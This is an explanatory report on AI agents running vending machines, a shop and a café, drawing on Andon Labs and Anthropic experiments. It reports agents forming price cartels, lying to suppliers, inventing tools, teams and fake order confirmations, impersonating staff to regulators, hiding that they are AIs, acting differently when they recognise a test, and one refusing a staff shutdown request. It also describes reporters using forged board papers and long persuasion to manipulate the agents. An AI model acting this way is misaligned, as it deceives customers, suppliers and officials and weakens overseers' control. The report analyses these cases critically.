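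Behaviour changed with the model, but in no consistent direction. Andon Labs found none of the earlier deceptions in Opus 4.8, but it still joined cartels and once raised its main drinks prices by about 34% after reaching an agreement. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it seemed to do so to avoid penalties, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had cited ethics and integrity.

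Fable 5, released soon afterwards, behaved worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 wrote to other agents about six times as often as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high. In one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

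Opus 5 fixed prices and then cheated its partners. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for the Chinese model Kimi, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across its six Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but still refused refunds and lied to suppliers. In one run, it asked for a discount to $1.00 per soda but was still paying $1.35. It told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price.

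Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it deliberately made something up. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol is the first GPT model the company has caught lying to suppliers. GPT-6 Astra never lied and has the highest score, so a model can do well in this simulation without deceiving anyone.

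### When the agent suspects that nobody is real

Several models wrote as though they knew they were in a simulation. Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time". Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Futurism quotes Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, who considers this a striking change from a few years ago, when models often did not realise they were AIs.

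The most serious doubt about the misconduct findings is that a model able to tell a game from a business might treat a real customer better than it treated Bonnie. But recognising a simulation can also improve a model's conduct. Opus 4.8 turned down one price agreement because it was "probably against the rules", and it might be less careful where it saw no sign of a test. Petersson cites Anthropic's reports that models behave differently when they recognise a simulation, and he accepts that this limits what Vending-Bench can show. Deception also happens outside simulations. The Stockholm café's agent posed as employees in emails to real officials.

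### What repetition can and cannot show

The simulation's main advantage is that Andon Labs can start two models on the same day with the same $500 and run the year again. Repeated runs matter because results can vary widely: in 2025, Sonnet looked like a capable manager in its best run and useless in its worst. The company can't compare models under equal conditions at its café in Stockholm. When it replaced the model there, the publicity around the opening had passed, so a change in results could have come from the model or from the customers. A simulated year is also cheap, costing $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which earned 93% as much.

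A final balance does not explain why an agent did well, as *AutoVend* (2026) points out in a survey of similar tests. These now include *AutoVend* itself and simulations of a supermarket and of online stores. Some of the tests trace gains and losses to individual decisions. Andon Labs does something similar less formally, by reading the agents' emails and reasoning.

The simulated world is also much narrower than a real shop. In the original version, one model generated the demand figures and played all the suppliers, so an agent could do well by learning how that model tended to respond. Nobody in the simulation drops a crate or misreads an instruction. Andon Labs has started to copy situations from its real businesses into simulations, which keeps some of the realism and lets it repeat them. For example, it replayed one listener's request to a radio station 25 times. But these simulations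 can only copy situations that have already happened, and real customers keep producing new ones. Anthropic described putting a real machine in its office as the logical next step after Vending-Bench.

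## Running an office vending machine

Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the vending business out of the simulator in early 2025. The first shop in Project Vend was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that they built the first version in about three days by reusing the Vending-Bench code and replacing the simulated parts. They expected the agent, Claudius, to study which snacks sold well and adjust its stock, but Anthropic's employees instead messaged it on Slack, a workplace chat service, to request unusual items.

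### From a Slack message to a metal cube

One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others soon wanted metal cubes too. In the first phase, a special order like this went through six steps.

1. The employee sends Claudius a request on Slack.
2. Claudius looks for suppliers with a web search tool. It was good at this, and quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods when someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk.
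3. Claudius quotes the customer a price.
4. Claudius emails what it takes to be a wholesaler but is really Andon Labs. The company's staff review large purchases and usually allow them.
5. Someone from Andon Labs brings the cube to the office. Claudius's instructions set an hourly charge for physical work, though it can ask questions for free.
6. The customer pays, for example through the payment app Venmo. The money is added to Claudius's balance, which is an entry in Andon Labs' database and not a real bank account.

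Claudius often quoted prices for the cubes before finding out what they cost, so it sold some of them at a loss.

### The first month's losses

Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month in this phase. It was instructed to make a profit and told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It did not go bankrupt, but the business lost money. Anthropic attributed the business's sharpest fall in value to a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius then priced below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

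Discounts caused further losses. Employees talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and other people then used those codes to negotiate lower prices than it had quoted. It also gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

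Claudius also missed chances to earn money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius said only that it would bear the request in mind. It raised a price in response to demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the neighboring staff fridge had it for free. It also told customers to pay into the account it had invented, so any who did would have sent their money to the wrong place.

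Claudius was bad at budgeting. In *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Lukas Petersson described an agent that tried to buy five items at about $500 each with roughly $1,600 in its account. When the purchase failed, it bought three, leaving about $100.

### The shopkeeper in a blue blazer

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Axel Backlund, who was writing to Claudius at the time, said his short messages had also offended it, because it expected formal business correspondence. During the argument, Claudius claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*.

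The next morning, Claudius told customers it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It eventually noticed that the date was 1 April, and then recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place. According to the notes, it learned at the meeting that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave customers this explanation and went back to work.

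Nobody knows what caused the episode or ended it. Anthropic points out that the setup had misled Claudius in some ways, for example by telling it that it was using email when it was on Slack. Petersson guessed that the invented meeting gave the model text that cancelled the effect of the earlier conversation, which was also invented. This is plausible for a system that treats its own notes as fact.

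### Price checks and better records

In the second phase, Anthropic ran Claudius on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Besides the customer database and access to purchase costs described earlier, Claudius got a web browser for comparing suppliers and a tool for creating payment links, which let it collect payment before ordering.

The business went from heavy weekly losses in April and May 2025 to steady profits from October, according to a chart described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Clothius, the merchandise agent, made a margin of over 40% on branded stress balls but lost about 50% on hats. Some tungsten cubes became profitable after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and began adding logos itself.

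Anthropic considers required procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius now had to check a requested product's cost and delivery time before replying. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. The check probably helped because it put the supplier's price into the model's input before Claudius wrote a quote. A model that tends to accommodate customers may still accept too small a margin, but it is less likely to sell below cost by accident.

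The rule was only an instruction in the prompt, which is a weak way to limit an agent. But unlike a rule against unwise discounts, it didn't require Claudius to refuse anyone, and a customer hoping for a bargain has little reason to argue against looking up a price.

These results can't show how much any one change contributed. Anthropic changed the model, tools, prompts and number of agents over the same months, and its employees were getting tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic did not keep a second shop on the old setup for comparison.

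### A manager with the same weaknesses

Andon Labs added the chief executive, Seymour Cash, because Claudius kept putting customers' wishes ahead of profit. Petersson said they wrote Seymour's instructions to make it as capitalistic as possible. Seymour set sales targets and a minimum margin of 50% on every product, and required Claudius to report back. Its arithmetic was unreliable. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a $15,000 target and said $12,287.25 remained, which was about $64 too little.

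After Seymour arrived, Claudius gave away half as many items and discounts fell by about 80%. But Seymour approved most requests for leniency, and refunds and store credits rose. These can cost more than discounts, because a discounted sale still brings in some money. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite Seymour's work as chief executive.

Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour would begin by insisting on margins, then agree to an exception when Claudius replied that a particular customer was in a difficult situation. After enough messages, the two agents held the same view. A price check gives Claudius new information, but Seymour ran on the same underlying model and was mostly rereading the customer's plea.

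Petersson hypothesizes that when two agents talk for a long time, their own messages fill their context windows and crowd out information about customers and sales, and that the models then fall back on the helpful manner they learned in training. When left alone overnight, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" and celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of supposed achievement. This fits his hypothesis only loosely, because such messages don't help anyone.

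Giving the agents separate jobs has worked better than having one supervise the other. By the time of the interview in June 2026, both ran on a newer Sonnet model. Seymour handled new projects, such as selling a mystery box, while Claudius dealt with daily requests and was less likely to quote too low a price. The agents could also use a browser to buy from Amazon. This created a new problem when Seymour told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it. Claudius was already at the checkout and read the message only after paying.

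### Forged votes and false board papers

Anthropic's employees also tried to mislead the agents about facts and rules. Seymour praised the onion contract mentioned earlier as innovative and proposed fixing a price of $0.65 a pound. The employee would then buy the onions in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the fixed price and the market price.

Claudius also ran the vote to choose a name for its future manager. One employee claimed without evidence that their whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion, and Claudius believed it. Petersson recalls that another participant said Apple's chief executive had promised the votes of all his employees, and that Claudius added 164,000 votes to the count. The vote then became an election for chief executive, and Claudius announced that a human employee called Mihir had won. Anthropic says that the project's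 overseers had to take back control, while Petersson remembers the winner resigning the next day.

The *Wall Street Journal* tested both versions of the shop over three weeks from mid-November 2025. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine, describes the test in an article reprinted by To Vima. The first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a few colleagues could reach it. Once nearly 70 journalists had access, one spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a day of free goods. After another journalist cited an invented company rule, the agent cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in debt, though the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

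The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour in charge, refused price cuts for a while. Then a reporter gave Claudius a forged company document and false board minutes suspending Seymour's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed them on to Seymour, who accepted them after some discussion, and the machine gave everything away again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals and limits because its context window had filled up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, added that the model had fewer safeguards than the one Anthropic offers the public. Either could have contributed, but a full context window doesn't easily explain why Claudius accepted the forged papers, since it had just received them. It had no independent way to check who sat on its board, so a model with more safeguards might have accepted them too.

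The newspaper trial also fits a pattern that Backlund had described that summer in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He said Claudius usually resisted tricks that took only one or two messages, but always gave in when someone built up a story over ten or more. The false Apple votes were one of the exceptions, because they worked after only a couple of messages.

### Incidents at seven machines

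Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven machines at AI companies and related businesses. They ran on six models, served more than 500 people and took over $14,000 in sales. No agent made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in. The company anonymised the incidents in the report, so some may come from Anthropic's office. It chose them as examples and did not measure how often such failures occurred.

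The largest loss on paper began when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" and offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for 1,000 of these credits, which came to $50,000 in credit for $1,000. The agent agreed, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. Andon Labs calls this a $49,000 loss, although the shop had promised future goods rather than handed over cash.

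During the same promotion, the agent accepted orders for special items at $1 each, including a Tesla Cybertruck. After a customer questioned the finances, the agent calculated that goods costing about $493,345 would bring in $40, asked Andon Labs for guidance, and then cancelled orders. Andon Labs found that such reminders about profit and feasibility often helped. At one customer's request, the agent had also been rating its customers' trust and business value in every message, and it seemed to give those scores more weight than profit.

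Other agents made up facts to satisfy whoever was asking. One running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a human to approve. When Backlund questioned it, the agent gave the tool's name and listed its inputs. When he warned that it might be shut down for lying, it offered to stop using the tool but did not admit that the tool did not exist. An agent on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, invented a pricing team. When asked for the team members' names, it reasoned that it should not fabricate real names, then supplied four. It also produced a false safety inspection report with a link to a nonexistent document.

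Backlund told the podcast about an agent that falsely said it had placed an order. When asked for proof, it emailed itself a fake order confirmation and forwarded it to Andon Labs. Backlund was unsure whether to call this deception or an attempt to justify an earlier mistake. Either way, inventing evidence is worse than a memory error because it can mislead someone who checks.

Human approval stopped several of these mistakes from having consequences. An agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asking to license language-processing algorithms for its customer, but a reviewer blocked it. In another case, someone copied an Andon Labs employee's name on Slack and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5. The agent received only names from Slack, so it could not tell the two people apart. No purchase went through because a human still had to approve it.

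Agents could also overreact to small delays. An agent acting as chief executive had to wait for Andon Labs to process some refunds, and after 30 minutes without an answer it was writing about a nuclear apocalypse and the destruction of its empire. It also created many useless notes and tasks while customers waited. However, Andon Labs found no agent that refused a shutdown or collected sensitive information from customers.

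### *Fortune*'s test and the comparison with humans

The later agent Vendo was harder to fool. In *Fortune*'s 2026 test, it rejected the forged hotel letter described earlier and refused requests for firearms, edible insects and marijuana. Lichtenberg reports that it also refused when a staff member asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. That refusal would be sensible if any customer could ask for this, but worrying if the staff member had authority over the agent.

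This does not show how much better Vendo was than the *Journal*'s Claudius. Vendo dealt with about 25 people and Claudius with nearly 70. Vendo's job was to get supplies for a conference, while Claudius had been told to run a shop at a profit. Petersson said that Vendo worked well on a single task but became overwhelmed when people asked for a hundred things at once, which fits the lost orders described earlier.

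At the same conference, Petersson said that after six months the machine at Anthropic was running so well that it was almost boring. After a year, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Fortune's *Anthropic let an AI run a vending machine business in its office* (2026) also quotes his prediction that AI-run businesses will replace many established companies. He is chief executive of a company that builds such businesses, so he has an interest in people believing this.

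The profits from October 2025 support the claim that the agents became competent at the job, but neither company published a comparison with a person running the same machines for the same customers. The only direct comparison with a person comes from the original simulation, which one person played for five hours. With the real machines, humans continued to deliver goods, fill shelves and help the agents resolve problems with customers. Anthropic's report does not say whether its profit figures include the cost of that work or of running the models.

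A skilled manager may also have little room to do better in a small office shop. If so, Petersson could be right about vending machines, but we couldn't infer much from that about larger businesses. He estimated that AI could already run a vending company, but was two years away from running something like Walmart and five years away from running a health-care business.

### Does training to be helpful cause the leniency?

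Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. The discounts and refunds fit this explanation, and so do the invented tool and pricing team. Andon Labs found that nearly all the deception at its machines involved making something up to please a customer, and it saw the same eagerness to please in every agent it ran, including those on OpenAI's models.

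A desire to please customers does not explain all of Claudius's losses, and poor information and planning explain part of what looks like generosity. An agent that mainly wanted to please would have accepted the $100 offered for Irn-Bru, which would have satisfied the customer and earned a large profit. Claudius also invented a payment account, which helped nobody. Selling cubes below cost did please customers, but Claudius had no routine for checking what it had paid, and it sold at a loss less often once it had better records and procedures.

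Believing false claims is a separate problem from being too kind. Claudius accepted the forged board papers because it thought the board had authority over it, and a ruthless manager might also obey its board. Petersson noticed that a model often identifies an act as illegal when asked directly, but not when a customer leads it towards that act.

Anthropic's explanation also doesn't easily account for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic trained that model as an assistant too, but it withheld refunds and lied to suppliers in the simulated vending business. It may have behaved differently because its instructions measured success only by its final bank balance. But Seymour Cash was also under strong instructions to make money, and it still approved most requests for leniency. So the newer model or the simulated customers may have mattered more than the prompt.

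Petersson thinks the change came from newer training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for succeeding at tasks. He believes the models in the first shop behaved like assistants who fetched whatever anyone asked for, and that later models do this less. If he is right, that would support the idea that training caused the leniency and show that assistants can become less lenient. A direct test would give the same shop and customers to two versions of one model that differed only in how much they had been trained to be helpful.

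## Running a shop and a café with human staff

A shop or café needs employees whenever it is open, while a vending machine needs only occasional refilling. An agent running a shop or café therefore has to find people, plan their shifts and respond when they don't turn up. Andon Labs has tried this twice. Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026, run by an agent called Luna, which uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Café opened in Stockholm eight days later, run by Mona, which at first used Google's Gemini. The company told both agents to make a profit, and neither had done so as of the latest reports.

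### Contractors, permits and a sketch

Luna found painters and other contractors on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review afterwards. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that Luna also applied for a loan. Local artists dealt with the agent directly. Axios reports that one of them, Melissa Ayr, filled out forms and then negotiated with Luna over which of her pieces the shop would show and on what terms.

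According to Andon Labs' account, which PYMNTS summarises, the agent Mona began by reading the café's lease and listing tasks in order of priority. These included registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting a deadline for a $13,000 deposit. Many Swedish online services require BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to individuals and that an agent can't obtain. The police service for outdoor seating permits did not require it, so Mona applied there itself. It attached a sketch of the street, which it had generated without having seen the location. The police sent the sketch back for revision but later granted the permit.

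Willison, who quotes this episode on his blog, thinks it is unethical for such experiments to take up the time of people who never agreed to take part. He wants the operator to check any outgoing action that affects others. Human applicants also submit poor sketches, but most of them could look at the street first. Suppliers lose time too. After a mistake in an order, Mona often sends them several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel it. The café's accounts don't include any of this lost time, so even a profitable month would make the agent look more effective than it was.

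Still, both businesses opened with premises, permits and staff. Setting up a business is mostly forms, emails and calls, and most of these tasks end when someone signs or approves something.

### Telephone interviews and borrowed names

Luna advertised on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and interviewed applicants by phone. Backlund told Observer that Luna didn't always disclose that it was an AI, and sometimes chose not to. Luna told an Andon Labs employee that leading with this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". But in at least one interview, when an applicant remarked that Luna's camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face, according to bzh.life.

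Mona's job advertisement stated in its first line that an AI was doing the hiring. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), an account of a visit in June, reports that about 30 people applied, including some with doctorates and some who worked in technology. Mona passed over them and interviewed Kajetan Grzelczak, who had four years' experience making coffee. He told the news agency AFP that he at first thought the advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April (AFP's report is carried in Greek in Newsbeast's *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*). He got the job after a 30-minute voice interview.

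Mona found an experienced barista despite the disclosure, which counts against Luna's prediction. But the advertisement puzzled the man who got the job and seems to have attracted people more interested in AI than in coffee, which gives some support to Luna's concern about confusion. One vacancy in another country can't show how many good applicants stayed away. Even if Luna's prediction was right, it was a poor excuse for not disclosing, because disclosure would have deterred people who don't want an AI manager, and they had the most to gain from knowing.

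Mona was less open with officials. It emailed regulators in the names of two employees, at least partly about a licence to serve alcohol. Observer reports that Mona posed as a member of staff because it believed officials would give priority to a human. This is worse than Luna's omission of a fact about itself, because Mona made a false claim and used the names of real people, who might later have had to answer for statements they never made.

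Both agents hid that they were AIs because they expected people to treat an AI less favourably than a human. Yet Mona had been open with job applicants about being an AI weeks earlier. As Andon Labs described them, Mona's instructions told it to be friendly and profitable and did not mention honesty about its identity. An operator who wants consistent disclosure would do better to have the harness add a line to each outgoing email than to rely on the agent to disclose each time.

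### Candles, gloves and eggs

Within two weeks of the opening, Bloomberg published *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). An employee said Luna kept ordering candles in every size, scent and shape, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on *New York Times* reporting. Luna also bought 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff toilet, which ended up on sale in the shop. Its logo, a plain smiling face, was printed on mugs and clothing, but some items came back from the printer with only a circle. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna also bought $700 worth of prints of its own art and often reordered products that weren't selling.

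Luna was firmer about prices than the early vending agents. The shop has no price tags, so customers pick up a telephone by an iPad and ask. Spider's Web reported prices of $28 for a mug, $14 for a handful of pistachios and $10 for a bar of soap. One customer told Axios he had tried to "gaslight" Luna over a $75 hoodie, but Luna gave him no discount and refused to tell him its margins.

At the café, Mona made mistakes in the timing of its orders as well as the quantities. It missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. It also placed ten separate orders with a supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. It bought far too much bread on some days and missed the bakeries' deadlines on others, forcing the baristas to take sandwiches off the menu, the Associated Press reports.

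Hanna Petersson's explanation is that old orders had left the context window. That could account for the 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves if they came from several orders, but a single careless bulk order would have produced the same stock. It fits the ten orders in two days less well, because the window would have had to fill up within a few hours for each order to be gone before the next. Mona may have ordered each item as soon as it noticed a need, without waiting to combine them.

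Other purchases had nothing to do with forgotten orders. Andon Labs says that Mona bought the canned tomatoes because fresh ones for the sandwiches were spoiling too quickly. The agent remembered the problem but chose a solution that was obviously unsuitable for sandwiches. The 120 eggs were a similar case. When the baristas told Mona that they had no stove, it suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

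Luna's candle orders are even harder to explain by a short memory. In its post for Andon Market, the agent lists procurement, inventory and sales data among the tools it can use. Even if every earlier order had left its context window, it could have looked up how many candles it had and how many it was selling, so it either didn't check or ordered more anyway.

Andon Labs later moved Mona from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Grzelczak told Nextgov/FCW that the agent now checked supplies down to the last box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. On the day of the visit, the café had no cinnamon buns because Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable. The new model may have overcorrected, but the café was also nearly out of money by then, and a careful human manager might have cut orders too.

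### Shifts, deliveries and messages at night

The day after the shop's grand opening, Luna found that it had got the staffing schedule wrong and emailed employees to ask whether someone could come in, according to a Business Insider report relayed by Claw Times. Luna also scheduled too few people for a busy weekend, but changed the schedule after the staff discussed it with the agent. Spider's Web reports that scheduling mistakes once closed the shop for several days. Andon Labs protects the workers from some of the consequences by having people at the company sort out the pay when Luna cancels a shift.

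In Stockholm, one of Mona's emergency grocery orders arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. Nextgov/FCW describes what appears to be the same delivery, on a Sunday, and reports that Mona had not accounted for the driver having no key, no door code and no way to leave the boxes. The agent also accepted a booking for a 150-guest event but did not tell the staff.

Mona messages the baristas on Slack at all hours of the day and night, and Swedish workplaces frown on late-night messages. Grzelczak also told AFP that Mona sometimes handles leave incorrectly. The late messages would be easy to fix, since the harness could hold anything that isn't urgent until the next shift. The problems with the delivery and the event are harder to fix because the agent has to predict what other people will know and be able to do at a particular time and place.

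### Seventeen late arrivals in 23 shifts

In the spring Luna wrote an attendance policy for the shop's employee handbook. One worker then turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had lost track of the policy, and for months it gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no action under the contract, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

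*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) recounts other incidents from Andon Labs' post about the case. When the worker asked to buy snacks with the company card, Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, the worker said they were going to the store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

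The dismissal in August 2026 went through several stages.

1. Andon Labs stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules, then to assess whether the worker was still a good fit.
2. Luna suggested a formal warning. This detail comes from MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*.
3. After further guidance from the company, Luna recommended ending the employment.
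4. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.
5. Luna proposed a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have lacked the qualifications. Andon Labs thought the agent had been too quick.

Barmann gives Luna a larger part in the fourth stage, saying that it followed the proper procedure and informed the worker and the other staff. Both versions can be right, since Andon Labs is the legal employer and Luna handles most communication with employees.

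Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* repeats a description of the case as the first known firing of a human by an AI manager. The stages above support a more modest claim, because Luna made its recommendation only after its operator had raised the question and responded to a milder answer with more guidance. The judgement was still largely Luna's if that guidance was a reminder of what the policy required, but mostly Andon Labs' if it was a hint that a warning would not do. Barmann also felt that the humans had led the agent to its decision.

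We can learn more about Luna's memory from the forgotten policy than from the napkins. Luna found the rules when someone told it to search for them, so its notes had survived, but for months nothing had prompted it to look. Ordinary software that compared arrival times with the handbook would have flagged the problem within a week or two.

Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. The Hustle reports that Luna was also lenient in other ways. It answered "no worries" to late arrivals, granted days off even when that meant closing the shop, offered to lend an employee money and nearly broke labour laws. Claudius, which runs on a model from the same company, similarly gave discounts to whoever asked. But Petersson doesn't expect the leniency to last. He told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals", and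 that people might not want to live with the result if such models could fire them. The misconduct of later Claude models in the simulated vending business lends some support to this worry. At Andon Market, the protection against a harsher Luna is the human review in the fourth stage, which doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

### What the employees think of their managers

Grzelczak has worked under two versions of Mona. In the spring he told reporters that it was a surprisingly good boss. It communicated well and let him speak his mind and add his own items to the menu, and he found the job much nicer than his jobs at other cafés, according to Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*. He was also satisfied with his pay. By June, after the change of model, he said that Mona used to consider an idea without pushing but now checked up on everything. It still listened on small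 matters. When he asked for a proper sandwich fridge, Mona looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate, but it agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance after he explained that they went bad before anyone bought them.

He is one employee, and the café's finances had worsened between the two accounts, so the model may not explain the whole difference. He wasn't worried about losing his job to an AI, but he told the Associated Press that middle managers should be worried about theirs.

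The shop's staff have given fewer detailed accounts. The Hustle sums up the view of employees and Andon Labs at both businesses as "kind, but sometimes dumb". Ynetnews reports that other workers found being managed by an AI "nauseating and disgusting", but it is unclear whether they worked at Andon Market. Pay is probably the most concrete complaint. Luna's employees earn between $22 and $24 an hour without health insurance, according to Spider's Web. Barmann's article links to an April story, also on SFist, whose headline says that Luna paid female employees less. With so few employees, a pay gap can't establish a general bias, but a human employer would have to explain it.

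### How much the shop would have to sell

Soon after the opening, Luna said it could turn a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought this unlikely. They were right. According to bzh.life, Luna put the shop's break-even point at about $500 a day, but a rough calculation shows that this figure is incomplete.

- Rent of $7,500 a month comes to about $247 a day.
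- Two people working 40 hours a week at $23 an hour cost $1,840 a week, or about $263 a day, before payroll taxes.
- Rent and wages together come to about $510 a day before the shop has bought anything to sell.
- If half of each sale goes to the supplier, the shop must sell about $1,020 worth of goods a day to cover the $510.

The break-even figure of $1,020 a day assumes a 50% margin, the minimum that Seymour Cash, the vending business's chief executive, demanded. With a 60% margin, the shop would break even at about $850 a day. Luna's $500 is about right if it means what remains after paying for the goods, but much too low if it means sales. To take in $1,020 a day, the shop would have to sell about 36 of its $28 mugs every day of the year.

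Luna later estimated monthly revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, or roughly $200 to $260 a day, and monthly costs at about $14,300. Excluding rent, the costs come to $6,800, which is less than two full-time wages at the reported rates, even before any spending on stock. Either the employees work less than full time, or Luna's cost estimate is incomplete.

It is unclear how much the shop lost in total. According to bzh.life, it had lost about $13,000 by late April, but Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes about $13,000 as money that Luna had spent. Some of that money would have bought candles and books that the shop could still sell, so not all of it would be a loss.

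The Hustle wrote that the shop was "down $62k" after four months. Luna's monthly estimates imply a loss of $25,000 to $33,000 over that time, or $38,000 to $46,000 with the early spending of $13,000. At the low end, about $62,000 of the $100,000 would be left, so somebody may have mistaken the remaining money for the loss. But the fuller costs calculated above imply a loss of about $12,000 a month, or about $61,000 in total with the early spending, which is close to the published figure. Either way, the shop was losing money. A visitor in April saw few customers and two employees with little to do, according to iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF*.

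### A café that boomed and failed in the same week

*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 12 May 2026) described Mona as driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS reported in a headline that business had "boomed". The two articles covered nearly the same sales. PYMNTS reported 44,000 kronor (about $4,660) in the first two weeks, while Landymore used the Associated Press's figure of $5,700 since the opening.

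The articles differ because PYMNTS counted revenue, while Landymore compared revenue with spending. More than $16,000 of the original budget of about $21,000 had been spent, much of it on setup costs. Landymore blamed needless supplies, but a few thousand gloves and napkins would have cost far less than $16,000. If the $13,000 deposit came out of Mona's budget, it would explain most of the spending, and the landlord might later return it.

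The early revenue was also less reliable than it looked, because two deals brought in more than a quarter of the two-week total. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The deals show some commercial skill, but a café can't count on such offers every fortnight. In its first week the café served 50 to 80 customers a day, according to AFP, and took 10,000 kronor, according to Backlund. That is only about $2 to $3 per customer, so many may have come just to look.

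By June, a screen on the café's wall showed that its starting balance of 300,000 kronor had fallen to 18,486, or less than $2,000. The Associated Press reported a smaller budget, so Andon Labs may have added money. On the morning of Nextgov/FCW's visit, the balance fell by 715 kronor before lunch, and losing that much every day would have used up the rest in less than a month.

The café was still open in November, but Tuutti reports that it recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running Mona's model equalled or exceeded the café's revenue. Luna had written in April that novelty brings people in once and that the quality of the shop has to bring them back. The Stockholm figures fit that pattern, though a new café under a human manager can lose its first customers too. Revenue on such days could not also pay for the baristas and the rent, so Andon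 Labs is almost certainly covering the difference.

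## Starting and growing online businesses

A new website has no passersby, so its owner has to find people who might want the product and persuade them to trust a seller they have never heard of. The vending and shop agents mostly skipped this step and started with whoever turned up. Even on its slowest days, the Stockholm café gets a few customers because people walk past its door.

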